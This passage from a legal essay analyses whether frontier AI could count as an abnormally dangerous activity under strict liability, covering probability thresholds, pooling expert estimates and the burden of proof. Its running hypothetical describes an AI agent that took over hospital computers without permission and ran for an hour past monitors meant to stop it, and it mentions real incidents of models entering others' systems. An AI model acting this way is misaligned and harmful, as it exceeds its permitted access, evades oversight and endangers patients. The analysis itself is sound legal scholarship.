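With a threshold that low, the burden of proof would hardly matter, because few honest witnesses could rule out a one-in-80-trillion chance of anything. In practice the developer would have to prove that catastrophe was impossible.

Tiny probabilities of enormous benefits cause a similar problem. If a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction, perhaps it also has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction, by helping to stop a pandemic. *Koos* and the Third Restatement leave benefits out of the test, which makes sense when the only issue is who pays. But a judge persuaded by eight expected deaths should at least notice that the same calculation could also give eight expected lives saved.

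Courts rarely decide cases by multiplying the probability of harm by its severity. Judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that carelessness depends on whether a precaution costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. Wright, in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, finds that courts seldom mention this test in negligence cases and that it almost never explains their decisions. Hand referred to it in only eleven opinions and, by Wright's count, applied it in none. Reynolds (1981), in *Strict Tort Liability*, describes a similar pattern in cases on abnormally dangerous activities. Judges tended to give most weight to whether the activity suited its location, whether the utmost care could remove the danger, and whether the activity was unusual. A judge can accept that severity makes up for some lack of probability without accepting that it always does so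 in exact proportion.

### Possible limits

The most obvious limit is a minimum probability, below which severity no longer matters. Reynolds cites a Utah decision, *Southwick v. Mullen* (1967), for the view that negligence law should apply when the likelihood of harm is remote. A minimum would exclude the dangerous wheat, but someone still has to choose the number, and it means little until the judge has specified the activity and the period it covers.

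A judge could instead limit how much severity counts, for example by treating every harm above a million deaths as equally grave. A 0.38 percent chance of extinction would then count as 3,800 expected deaths, and a one-in-a-billion chance as a thousandth of a death. The judge would be saying only that a million deaths and the death of everyone are both as grave as this test requires, though treating them alike may sound callous. *Bella* supports leaving the choice of limit to the judge, since it describes gravity as a value judgment. Multiplying probability by deaths without a limit also involves a value judgment, namely that 8.2 billion deaths are exactly 8,200 times as bad as a million.

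A court could also require a known mechanism. The judges in *McLane* had heard no evidence of how often stored gas explodes, but they knew from published literature that it explodes when it mixes with air in certain proportions and meets heat or a spark. The hospital families can describe their accident in similar detail, because agents have already entered computer systems without permission and hospitals depend on such systems. Someone who claims that wheat will end the world can't describe how it would happen. Extinction through loss of control falls in between, because researchers have observed some of the early steps on a small scale, but the later ones are conjecture.

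This limit seems to measure the quality of a claim better than a bare minimum does, but it can't replace a probability. It is easy to understand how a meteorite could make a chemical plant explode, but that doesn't make the explosion likely.

Foreseeability limits liability less than one might expect. The Third Restatement requires it, and Lord Bingham asked whether the defendant recognized, or should have recognized, an exceptional danger. These tests protect a developer from liability for complete surprises, but a harm is arguably foreseeable, however improbable, once respected scientists have published a warning about it.

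The most useful limit is probably a comparison with other activities. The Oregon Supreme Court said in *McLane* that storing gas would not be abnormally dangerous if a company could store it as safely as a usual industrial commodity. This comparison fits the word "abnormally". If, as far as anyone can tell, every new technology has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction, then that chance is normal. A plaintiff suing over AI would have to show that frontier models are much more dangerous than ordinary software, and preferably about as dangerous as something courts have already classified as abnormally dangerous, such as hauling gasoline.

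Such comparisons won't settle every case. Courts classified most of the older activities without measuring how often they went wrong, so there are few figures to compare with. Reynolds also mentions a court that declined to call welding with an oxygen-acetylene torch inherently dangerous, though it saw many of the same dangers in blasting. Even judges can be unsure of the result. In a suit between Schuck and Reinland, the Washington Court of Appeals found the activity abnormally dangerous but also decided the other claims, partly because the assessment was so difficult that a higher court might reverse it.

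A judge who wanted to accept *McLane* without condemning every activity could reasonably require both a known mechanism and a risk well above that of ordinary industry. The hospital families would meet both conditions on the engineer's invented figures. A plaintiff relying on extinction would find it harder to show a known mechanism, and would need a better source than a forecast made in 2022 to show that the risk is high enough.

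### From gas tanks to a new kind of hazard

The Oregon judges were dealing with local hazards that people already understood, as were the English judges who decided *Rylands*. Lord Bingham notes that reservoir disasters had occurred in 1852 and 1864, and that everyone involved in *Rylands* must have had such events in mind. In these cases, the courts were considering a slight likelihood of something that had already happened somewhere, whereas AI has caused no comparable catastrophe.

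In its decision on the exploding magazine, the Supreme Court of Alaska applied strict liability to explosives without weighing the Restatement's factors, but said that the full six-factor analysis "may well be necessary" for "unique hazards". A plaintiff suing over AI can't skip the analysis, as one suing over dynamite can. The passage still helps the plaintiff, because the court assumed that a unique hazard might qualify for strict liability after that analysis.

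Some courts have been slow to extend strict liability even to familiar hazards. Maine's highest court refused to impose it for blasting in 1950 and changed its mind only in 2009, by which time at least 41 states had adopted some form of it. Open Casebook's *Strict Liability (For Animals and Abnormally Dangerous Activities)* reprints the later decision, *Dyer v. Maine Drilling & Blasting*. The court reasoned, in terms that apply well beyond explosives, that anyone who creates "a substantial risk of severe harm" to others for personal gain should bear the costs. It also quoted a Massachusetts court's statement that the Second Restatement shifts attention from the nature of the activity to the nature and extent of the risk. On that view, an activity's novelty is no defense. But a developer would point out that "substantial" is a stronger word than "slight".

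The 1822 balloon case is the plaintiff's best example of a court applying strict liability to an unfamiliar technology. But anyone watching a balloon fall could see how it might hurt people, which isn't true of someone looking at a model's weights.

A partial dissent in *McLane* may be the better guide for AI. The majority relied on general knowledge that gas is explosive and classified its storage before any trial. Justice McAllister would have made the plaintiff prove the danger, because the hazards of storing gas in different forms and quantities were not so easy to determine. His colleagues could reasonably think such proof unnecessary for natural gas, but no judge can rely on general knowledge to find even a slight chance that a frontier model will kill everyone. A judge could therefore agree with everything in *McLane* and *Koos* and still rule against a plaintiff who proved how bad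 extinction would be but didn't prove that slight chance.

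## Deciding between conflicting estimates

A judge may hear expert estimates that differ by a factor of thousands. Suppose the plaintiff's experts put the chance that a model will cause an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, within two years of its release and despite reasonable care, at 20 percent, and the developer's experts put it at 0.01 percent. Weeks of organized argument hardly changed the estimates of the two groups that Rosenberg and colleagues brought together, so a trial probably won't make these witnesses agree either. But the judge only has to decide whether the true probability reaches the threshold probability, the lowest that the court would call highly significant.

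### Choosing a threshold

The best-known judicial guidance on what counts as a "significant" risk comes from a case about benzene, a chemical that causes leukemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It reasoned that nobody had shown any level to be safe, so employers should keep exposure as low as feasible. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the new limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality, said that OSHA could act only against significant risks and had not found one.

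Stevens wrote that if a drink of chlorinated water has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving someone a fatal cancer, the risk is clearly not significant. If regularly breathing gasoline vapor that is 2 percent benzene has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing someone, he wrote, a reasonable person "might well consider the risk significant". The plurality called the requirement "not a mathematical straitjacket" and declined to say which findings between those two figures, which are a factor of a million apart, would be enough.

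One of the figures in evidence fell inside that gap. An industry witness had testified that the old limit would cause at most two deaths among about 30,000 workers every six years. Over a 45-year career, that comes to a risk of about one in 2,000 for each worker. The plurality did not say whether that risk was significant.

These are all risks to one person, which makes them a better comparison for some AI cases than for others. A 0.1 percent chance of human extinction gives everyone alive a one-in-a-thousand chance of being killed, so a plaintiff who relies on extinction can fairly use Stevens's second example. The example works badly for the hospital families. If a million patients depend on a model that has a 1 percent chance of killing 51 of them in one incident, each patient's risk is only about one in two million, which sounds trivial even though a 1 percent chance of 51 deaths does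 not.

Nuclear regulators have published figures for whole accidents. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), records that in 1976 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety proposed a limit of one in a million per reactor per year for a serious accident. By "serious" the committee meant about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized jet airliner. The NRC's 1986 policy statement proposed the same number as a guideline for a large release of radioactive material. The advisory committee also wanted the yearly chance of a core melt, which need not hurt anyone outside the plant, to be below one in 10,000.

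The formal goals in the 1986 statement limit nuclear risks relative to other risks. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. The same ratio applies to cancer deaths among people within ten miles.

By these standards, the risk in the engineer's invented model of a hospital disaster looks alarming. A 2 percent chance over two years is about 1 percent a year, or 10,000 times the limit the committee proposed for an accident as bad as an airliner crash.

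None of these figures binds a court in a tort case. The benzene decision interprets a federal statute on workplace safety, whereas abnormal danger is a matter of state common law. The nuclear goals don't even bind reactor operators the way a rule would. An NRC staff paper says the policy statement "was not a regulation", and in 1990 the commission told its staff that risk calculations were still too uncertain for the numbers to serve as licensing standards. The goals are also ambitious targets for how safe a reactor ought to be, and an industry can miss such a target without being abnormally dangerous. According to the policy statement, a plant that exceeds the 0.1 percent ratio doesn't necessarily impose a significant additional risk.

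A judge can still use the figures to see what careful institutions worry about. The rest of this example uses a threshold of a 1 percent chance of an incident with more than 50 victims over a model's two years in service. That would allow the developer far more risk than the nuclear figures do.

A developer may object that judges should not invent such a number. Justice Rehnquist made a similar complaint in the benzene case, calling the choice "one of the most difficult issues that could confront a decisionmaker" and one he thought Congress had to make. But judges already make comparable choices without an agreed number. They may detain defendants they consider dangerous before trial, and *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violence, notes that the law has never settled how probable a future crime must be to justify detention.

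Often the judge won't need an exact threshold. If the lowest credible estimate is 2 percent, and the judge is sure that anything above 1 percent is highly significant, the plaintiff wins on this point. The developer wins on it if even the highest credible estimate is too low. In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, the sceptics' final estimate was 0.12 percent and the worried group's was 20 percent. Those figures cover all AI until 2100, so a court couldn't apply them directly to one developer, but they show how much the threshold matters. Both estimates exceed a threshold of 0.1 percent, but if the threshold were 1 percent, the result would depend on which group the judge believed.

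This shortcut works only if the judge is willing to find some estimates not credible. Otherwise a developer could always defeat it by finding one witness who puts the risk at one in a billion.

### Three ways to combine the estimates

In the example, the estimates of 20 percent and 0.01 percent fall on either side of the 1 percent threshold. Suppose the judge finds the developer's experts more convincing and gives them 70 percent of the weight, leaving 30 percent for the plaintiff's. The judge could defensibly use those weights in at least three ways.

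The weighted average is

0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 0.01% ≈ 6%.

The weighted geometric mean, which in effect averages the orders of magnitude, is

0.2^0.3 × 0.0001^0.7 ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%.

The judge could also ask how likely the true figure is to be above 1 percent. It is above 1 percent only if the plaintiff's experts are right, so the probability is 30 percent.

| Method | Result | Needed to win | Who wins | Weight at which the plaintiff would win |
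|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 6% | at least 1% | plaintiff | about 5% |
| Weighted geometric mean | 0.1% | at least 1% | developer | about 61% |
| Chance that the true figure exceeds 1% | 30% | more than 50% | developer | more than 50% |

The average barely depends on how low the developer's estimate is. It would still be 6 percent if the developer's experts had said zero. The geometric mean is extremely sensitive to low estimates. It would drop to about one in three million if the developer's experts had said one in a billion, and to zero if they had said zero, regardless of the other estimates. If a judge announced in advance that the court would use the geometric mean, developers would have a reason to hire the most extreme sceptic they could find. Using the average would give plaintiffs a similar reason to look for an expert who says 90 percent.

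If the 30 percent means that the plaintiff's experts have a 30 percent chance of being right, the serious choice is between the average and the chance that the risk exceeds the threshold. The geometric mean isn't the probability of anything the court cares about in that case, though it is defensible as a summary of where a panel's opinion is centered. Lohn describes a close relative of it, logarithmic pooling, as a way to combine experts who have read the same material and reached different conclusions. Much AI forecasting is like this, with a second expert adding an opinion but no new evidence.

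Common sense supports using the average. Suppose a factory has ten boilers that look identical. Three have hidden cracks and a 20 percent chance each of exploding this year, and the other seven have a 0.01 percent chance each. If the owner picks one at random and lights it, most people would say that the owner has created a 6 percent risk of an explosion, and few would call the choice safe because the boiler was probably sound.

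*Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (2013) argues that probabilities of probabilities add nothing to the analysis of uncertainty. On that view, the 6 percent already includes the judge's doubts about the experts. The NRC also uses averages when it compares a plant with its safety goals, though it tells its staff to examine the uncertainty behind them. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that rough figures are often the only ones available, since even the engineers who worried about the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to draw on.

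### What the plaintiff has to prove

Legal scholars have argued about whether uncertainty in an estimate should count against the party who relies on it. Kaye (1987), in *Apples and Oranges*, answers an article by another law professor, Neil Cohen. Whether a coin of unknown bias lands heads six times in ten or 600,000 times in a million, the best estimate of its chance of heads is 0.6, but the estimate from a million tosses is far more secure. Cohen wanted the burden of proof to reflect this difference by requiring a plaintiff to show that the whole confidence interval, the range statisticians put around an estimate, was above the legal threshold.

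Kaye replies that this misunderstands confidence intervals. A 95 percent interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in about 95 percent of repeated samples. It doesn't measure how probable the plaintiff's story is, which is what a court needs to know. Kaye defends the conventional theory, in which the court compares a single number, its probability that the story is true, with 50 percent. The threshold is 50 percent because civil law treats mistakes in favor of either side as equally bad.

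In one of Cohen's examples, a seller sues for the price of a computer chip that got lost in the mail and has to prove that the chip worked. The seller tested 100 chips from the same batch, and 51 worked. On the conventional theory, the seller has shown a 51 percent probability that the lost chip worked. On Cohen's theory, the seller loses because the confidence interval extends down to 42.8 percent. The proportion of working chips in the batch matters here only as evidence about the lost one. If the contract had instead promised a batch in which at least half the chips worked, the proportion itself would be the fact in dispute, and the court would have to ask how likely it was to be at least half.

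A claim of abnormal danger is like the second contract, because the fact in dispute is itself a probability. Kaye's single number is then the chance that the risk reaches the threshold. In the example, that chance is 30 percent, so the plaintiff loses. Likewise, a U.S. Supreme Court plurality said OSHA had to show that long-term exposure to benzene "more likely than not" presented a significant risk.

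The last column of the table gives another reason to prefer this reading. If the judge uses the average, the plaintiff wins by persuading the judge that its experts have a one-in-20 chance of being right. If those experts were certain of catastrophe, a one-in-100 chance would be enough. The burden of proof would mean very little if a plaintiff could meet it with experts whom the judge thought almost certainly wrong.

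The boiler example is consistent with this. An inspector could prove that three in ten boilers had cracks, and the 6 percent would then be an established fact about lighting a boiler chosen at random. The judge's 30 percent instead measures how far the evidence falls short of proving the plaintiff's case, and the burden of proof exists to decide who loses when the evidence falls short.

The argument for using the average could still succeed. The other reading assumes that the probability of harm has a true value, as the Oregon judges did in *Koos* when they called it a fact in the natural world. That makes sense for field fires, which happen every year. It is less clear what the true probability would be for a catastrophe that could happen only once. A plaintiff could argue that "risk" in the Restatement means how dangerous the activity looks on all the evidence, which is 6 percent. The plaintiff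 could add that the danger of frontier AI is a legislative fact, to which the ordinary burden of proof may not strictly apply. Either argument would decide the case, so a judge who accepts one should say so.

Some scholars doubt that courts calculate probabilities at all. *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof* argues that in practice courts ask which side's account is more plausible. *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* (2013) expresses a similar idea mathematically, treating the preponderance standard as a ratio between the probabilities of competing accounts. With two groups of experts, the result is the same as before, because 30 is less than 70.

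The result can change if there are more than two groups of experts. Suppose the judge gives 40 percent of the weight to experts who put the risk at 20 percent, 35 percent to experts who say 0.01 percent, and 25 percent to experts who say 0.5 percent. The risk then has only a 40 percent chance of exceeding the threshold. But a judge who compared the accounts one at a time might find for the plaintiff, whose account is more plausible than either of the others. The developer's lawyer should therefore argue that the risk is "below 1 percent", a position with 60 percent of the weight, and not commit to 0.01 percent.

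A judge should also avoid multiplying the probabilities of the separate parts of the claim. Under the Third Restatement, the plaintiff has to show both that the risk is highly significant and that the activity isn't in common use. If the judge is 70 percent sure of each and they are independent, the chance that both are true is 49 percent, so the plaintiff seems to lose. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) replies that the law requires each part to meet the standard individually, so there is no reason to multiply them. It adds that choosing a legal standard is a matter of policy, which no theory of probability can settle.

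### Doubts about an expert's reasoning

So far the example has treated each estimate as simply right or wrong. But a very low estimate usually depends on an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which puts a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives its probability on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

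P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a developer's safety analysis puts the risk at one in a million. The judge thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the analysis is flawed, and that the risk would be 1 percent if it were. The overall risk is then

0.000001 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%.

That is a thousand times the developer's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Ord and colleagues use more cautious numbers in their own example, starting from a risk of one in a billion and assuming a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw and a one-in-a-thousand risk if there is one. The result is still just over one in a million.

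A developer can reasonably ask where the 10 percent comes from. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that journals would retract 0.1 to 1 percent of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Another study found errors in about 11 percent of the statistical results it sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, but these were mostly rounding and copying errors, and many probably did not affect the conclusions. Neither figure is strong evidence of how often an AI company's safety analysis is wrong. The plaintiff can answer that a paper may be seriously wrong without being retracted, and that fewer outsiders can check a company's analysis.

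Ord and colleagues suggest asking separately whether the theory and the model built on it are adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. In the hospital case, the theory might be that an agent's behavior in tests predicts its behavior at work. The model might assume that the monitors and the hospital's staff fail independently. If the judge is 95 percent sure of the theory, 90 percent sure of the model given the theory, and 99 percent sure of the arithmetic, the whole argument has about an 85 percent chance of being sound, so these individually small doubts add up to about a 15 percent chance of a flaw.

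Doubt raises the developer's estimate, even though a mistake could also have made it too high. Ord and colleagues explain that when an estimate is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. Doubt likewise lowers estimates close to 100 percent, and it makes little difference to those in between. Suppose the plaintiff estimates the risk at 20 percent, and there is a 10 percent chance that the argument behind this estimate is flawed. If the risk would be 0.01 percent in that case, the estimate falls only to 18 percent.

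They also answer the complaint that no argument could be good enough because any argument might contain a flaw. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion reduces the chance that a flaw undermines it. A developer could therefore strengthen its case by giving the court two separate reasons to think a disaster unlikely, such as reliable monitors and a hospital network that the agent can't reach.

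In the running example, doubt about the developer's reasoning raises the chance that the risk reaches the threshold. If the developer's argument has a 10 percent chance of being flawed, and the risk would then be at least 1 percent, that chance goes from 30 percent to

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 37%.

The plaintiff still loses. To get past 50 percent, the plaintiff must persuade the judge that there is about a 29 percent chance of such a flaw. That is a realistic aim for cross-examination, provided the plaintiff can also show that the risk would be at least 1 percent if the argument failed. If the 70 percent weight already allows for mistakes by the developer's experts, the judge would count the same doubt twice by adjusting it again.

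Johnson's *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) considers how a judge could assess such an argument without mastering the science. The main example is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that critics feared might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. In 1999 physicists gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the Large Hadron Collider might. In 2003 a group at CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, answered that any black holes would quickly evaporate, but the next year a pioneer of the evaporation theory questioned whether they would. CERN then commissioned a new argument, which relied partly on observations of stars. This history is a good reason not to take a confident safety argument at face value, though Johnson doesn't conclude that the collider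 was dangerous.

Johnson suggests judges look at whether the experts have careers at stake, and at how many judgment calls their argument needs. Judges can also compare what experts say about their own field with what they say elsewhere. The physicist Lisa Randall called the risk of dangerous black holes from the collider "essentially nonexistent", but when writing about the financial crisis, she said that experts can be shortsighted and have conflicts of interest. A plaintiff's lawyer could similarly compare a developer's testimony with its warnings to investors. The developer can ask the same questions about the plaintiff's witnesses, some of whom may have built careers on warning about AI.

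### Belief and plausibility

Lohn proposes a different way to record what an expert doesn't know. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, because a third of the sides you have seen have one. But you know of only one star among the six sides, so the evidence supports a star only to the extent of 1/6, which Lohn calls "belief". Two sides are blank, which leaves four that could have stars, so the "plausibility" of a star is 4/6. The gap between belief and plausibility is ignorance, and it would disappear if you saw the other three sides.

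If an expert on AI divides an answer in this way, belief fits the burden of proof better than plausibility, because it counts only what the evidence supports. Plausibility is high whenever people know very little. If nobody had studied a technology, the plausibility of its causing a catastrophe would be 100 percent. A judge who treated high plausibility as proof would be making the developer prove that its model was safe, much as OSHA tried to make industry prove that there was a safe level of benzene.

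Clermont, a law professor at Cornell, uses similar logic to rethink the standard of proof (2013). The court would compare its belief in the plaintiff's claim with its belief that the claim is false, leaving its ignorance out of the comparison. This could change the result in the running example, where the judge was 30 percent convinced that the risk was at least 1 percent. If the other 70 percent all reflects evidence of a lower risk, the plaintiff loses. But if only 20 percent reflects such evidence and 50 percent is ignorance, the plaintiff wins by 30 to 20. Lohn's formula for turning belief back into a probability divides the evidence for a claim by the total evidence for and against it, which gives 60 percent in the second case.

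The danger is that a plaintiff could also win by 2 percent to 1 percent, with the other 97 percent assigned to ignorance. A court that used this approach would have to insist on a reasonable amount of evidence before making the comparison.

The arithmetic becomes less dependable when a court combines several experts' estimates. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15 and 20 percent confident in a catastrophe. If their remaining doubt reflects only ignorance, their combined belief in a catastrophe is 32 percent, because each adds some evidence for it and neither has any against it. If their doubt reflects evidence against catastrophe, the combined belief falls to 3 or 4 percent, depending on which of two standard rules for conflicting evidence the analyst uses. Lohn admits that such rules can produce paradoxical results and that the method, like probability, is an attempt "to quantify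 the unknowable".

### Two findings on the same evidence

Suppose two judges hear the hospital families' case on the same evidence. The families' experts estimate a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, and the developer's experts estimate 0.01 percent. The developer's figure comes from the safety case that assumed monitors would stop a runaway agent within a minute. In fact, one agent ran for an hour before staff shut it down by hand. Nobody was hurt, and the engineers can't explain why the monitors failed. Both judges set the threshold for a highly significant risk at 1 percent and give the families' experts 30 percent of the weight.

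A finding for the families might read:

> The defendant's estimate depends on monitors that stop an agent within a minute. Those monitors failed for an hour, and the defendant does not know why. Staff caught that agent, but the court has no good reason to think a busy hospital would catch the next one. The court finds a 40 percent chance that the defendant's analysis is wrong and that the true risk is at least 1 percent. This finding, together with the weight the court gives the plaintiffs' experts, makes it 58 percent likely that the risk reaches the threshold, so the plaintiffs have proved a highly significant risk.

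A finding for the developer might read:

> The monitors failed once, and staff stopped the agent before it hurt anyone. This shows that the defendant's analysis is imperfect, but not how often such a failure would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and the plaintiffs offered little evidence on that point. The court finds a 10 percent chance that the analysis is wrong by enough to bring the risk to 1 percent. It is therefore only 37 percent likely that the risk reaches the threshold. The plaintiffs note that the experts' estimates average about 6 percent, but they bear the burden of proof and cannot meet it with a high estimate that is probably mistaken.

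## When no probability can be given

The judges in those two findings had numbers to weigh. Suppose no expert in the hospital families' case will give one. The families' computer scientist testifies that agents like this one sometimes take over computers without permission, but neither she nor the developer's expert can say how often that will kill people. The developer's lawyer argues that the court can't find the risk highly significant without knowing how large it is. The families' lawyer replies that the developer has no basis for calling the danger small if it can't estimate the danger of its own product.

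The risk of catastrophe from frontier AI is unquantified, meaning that nobody can defend a numerical probability for it. Experts may lack a number for at least four reasons, some of which weaken a plaintiff's case much more than others.

### Why there may be no number

Often the harm has never happened, so there is no past rate to cite. This is the plaintiff's smallest problem, because a harm can be foreseeable before it first occurs, and an engineer can measure the steps that would lead to it, as in the model of the hospital disaster. The developer will point to its clean record, but a short record proves little. If every release carried a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, there would still be about a 60 percent chance of fifty releases in a row without one (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.6). Ruling out a 1 percent risk by the usual statistical standard would take about 300 releases without a catastrophe. Fifty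 such releases don't help the plaintiff either, since they are also what one would expect if the risk were zero.

In other cases, experts have plenty of data but can't agree on how to turn it into a probability. They may know how often an agent exceeds its permissions in tests but disagree about what that implies for a busy hospital. Such a harm is plainly foreseeable, and the plaintiff can meet the burden of proof if every calculation method the judge finds credible puts the risk above the threshold.

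People also call a risk unquantifiable when experts' probability estimates are far apart, which is part of Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about AI forecasts. A judge can weigh the experts or, as Lohn recommends, ask them how much evidence they have on each side. Their disagreement doesn't make the harm unforeseeable if respected scientists have warned of it.

The plaintiff's case is weak when nobody can describe how the harm would come about. If an expert says only that very capable systems might do something terrible that no one can yet imagine, the other side has nothing to test, and the judge can't tell whether the plaintiff's injury is of the kind the expert fears. A developer could foresee such a harm only in a very loose sense, and it is hard to see how a plaintiff could prove that the risk is high.

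We can know how an AI system could hurt people without knowing why it acts as it does. Perhaps nobody can explain why the hospital agent chose those servers, but everyone can see that the wards lost their monitoring and that patients died as a result. The plaintiff mostly needs to know how the harm could happen, whereas much of the talk about AI being mysterious is about why systems act as they do.

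Neither Restatement requires a numerical probability, and the Washington court that classified gasoline hauling as abnormally dangerous found a high degree of risk without one. So the developer can't win merely by pointing out that the plaintiff has no number, but the plaintiff still has to offer other evidence of the risk.

### What the fracking plaintiffs failed to prove

In *Ely v. Cabot Oil & Gas Corp* (2014), homeowners in Dimock Township, Pennsylvania, said that gas drilling had contaminated their water. They asked the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania to class hydraulic fracturing, or "fracking", as abnormally dangerous, which no American court had done before. Fracking cracks deep rock with high-pressure fluid to release gas.

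Magistrate Judge Martin Carlson decided all six of the Second Restatement's factors against the plaintiffs. Their rock engineer, Anthony Ingraffea, thought that if fluid had escaped, the likely cause was "faulty well design and/or construction", which is an opinion about negligence. None of their experts said that a properly built well was dangerous. The company produced a state legislative report citing a study of more than 200 water samples, taken before and after drilling, which found no major influence on the water. The company also showed that drillers had carried out more than 2.5 million fracturing treatments worldwide since 1949. Some of its other evidence was weaker, including a report by the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, but the plaintiffs had little evidence to rebut it. The district judge adopted Carlson's recommendation and granted summary judgment.

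AI developers will find a good deal to quote in this ruling. The plaintiffs argued that the court should wait for a trial because some facts were in dispute. Carlson replied that classification was a question of law, which he could settle on summary judgment even if the plaintiffs had some evidence on one of the factors. Families whose expert offers only general unease may therefore never reach a trial.

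The plaintiffs had also quoted the company's warnings to investors about the risks of its business. Carlson held that these were not an admission that drilling carried a high degree of risk. He noted that the company had given similar warnings about pipelines, which courts had already held not to be abnormally dangerous. Courts will probably treat an AI company's warnings to investors the same way. A report on whether a particular model could cause a catastrophe should be harder to dismiss, because the company wrote it to assess danger to the public.

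But *Ely* has less to do with unquantified risk than it first seems. The drilling company could show the court sixty years of experience, and no AI developer has a comparable record. A probability estimate wouldn't have helped the plaintiffs, because their evidence was about badly built wells. Carlson added in a footnote that he was not declaring the debate over fracking's safety closed. *Strict Liability for Earthquake Damage* (Watson 2016) points out that the six-factor test depends on context, so a ruling about groundwater need not settle a case about earthquakes caused by fracking. By the same reasoning, a court that refused to class AI as abnormally dangerous in a case about bad medical advice could still consider the question afresh in a case about cyberattacks.

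The families' expert should learn from Ingraffea's report. She has to say what can go wrong when a developer does everything properly, and ideally give an example.

### The collider suit

The case closest in subject to human extinction is *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008). Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, alleging that it could destroy the Earth in three ways. It might set off a runaway reaction that turned the planet into a "strangelet", a lump of exotic matter. It might create a tiny black hole that swallowed the Earth. Or it might produce a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with only one magnetic pole, that started another runaway reaction.

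The US government replied with a declaration from an Energy Department official, who attached a safety review by CERN, the collider's operator. The CERN group had found "no basis for any concerns" about new particles or forms of matter. Wagner and Sancho acknowledged that scientists had competing theories about what the collisions would do.

Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction without deciding who was right. The only possible ground for the suit was the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of their major actions. Gillmor concluded that the collider was not a major federal action because the United States had contributed $531 million, less than 10 percent of the construction cost, and had no vote at CERN. A Swiss suit failed because treaties with France and Switzerland give CERN immunity, as Physics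 World reported.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on a different ground in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). It held that Wagner had no standing, or right to sue, because a "speculative fear of future harm" is not an injury. An order against the US government wouldn't have stopped the collider anyway, since CERN controlled it and was not a party to the suit. The judges marked their decision as non-precedential.

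The phrase "speculative fear" has little bearing on the hospital families, though developers will like it. Wagner was unhurt and wanted to prevent a disaster, whereas the families have clearly suffered an injury because their relatives are dead. Standing would matter much more to a group that sued in federal court to halt AI development before anything went wrong. In June 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed *Clean Air Council, et al. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency, et al* (2026) because the plaintiffs had not alleged a "credible threat" that a probabilistic harm would materialize, though he let them amend their complaint. A group worried about AI could find that hard to allege without any estimate of the risk.

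So neither *Ely* nor *Sancho* holds that an unquantified risk defeats a claim for damages. The developer's best argument is that the plaintiff has to show that the risk is probably high enough, and a judge who has no idea how large the risk is can't find that. This is right if there is no number because there is no evidence. It is much less persuasive if there is a lot of evidence, such as a string of near misses, that nobody can reduce to a percentage. A plaintiff with such evidence will also have less trouble with the rule against speculative testimony.

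### Ignorance as a reason for liability

Henson argues that developers' ignorance of what their systems can do is a reason for strict liability. The designers of a machine learning system often can't explain how it reaches its results or predict what it will do next. Someone who sues for negligence normally has to show that the defendant should have foreseen the harm. If even the people who built the system couldn't have foreseen it, the injured person gets nothing, however serious the injury. Strict liability would allow compensation in such cases. Henson compares AI with atomic energy, whose creators also admitted that they did not fully understand how much harm it could do. Henson would also make insurance compulsory, on the model of the Price-Anderson Act.

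The argument that nobody understands frontier AI well enough to predict its behavior is strongest on whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk. A developer that can't predict how its system will behave will struggle to show that its precautions are enough. The argument is much weaker as evidence of how large the risk is, because a system that nobody understands might be capable of great harm or of very little.

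One of Henson's examples is a 2023 conversation with a journalist in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced a speech about wanting to be free, break its rules and destroy things. The speech was alarming, but the journalist had asked about the chatbot's "shadow self", so it didn't show that the chatbot could or would do any of this. The incidents of 2026, in which models got into other organizations' systems, are much better evidence for her point.

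The argument can also backfire under the Third Restatement, which requires a foreseeable risk. A plaintiff who argues that negligence law is inadequate because nobody could have predicted the harm gives the developer a defense to the strict liability claim. Henson avoids this by using the Second Restatement, whose factors don't mention foreseeability. Under the Third, the families should say that the developer could foresee agents taking over important computers, but not when or which ones, just as a gas company can foresee explosions without knowing which tank will leak.

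The nuclear comparison is only partly sound for a similar reason. By the 1950s scientists knew a great deal about how radiation kills people, but the private nuclear industry lacked a record of accidents. Someone who relies on the comparison should be able to describe how AI would cause harm.

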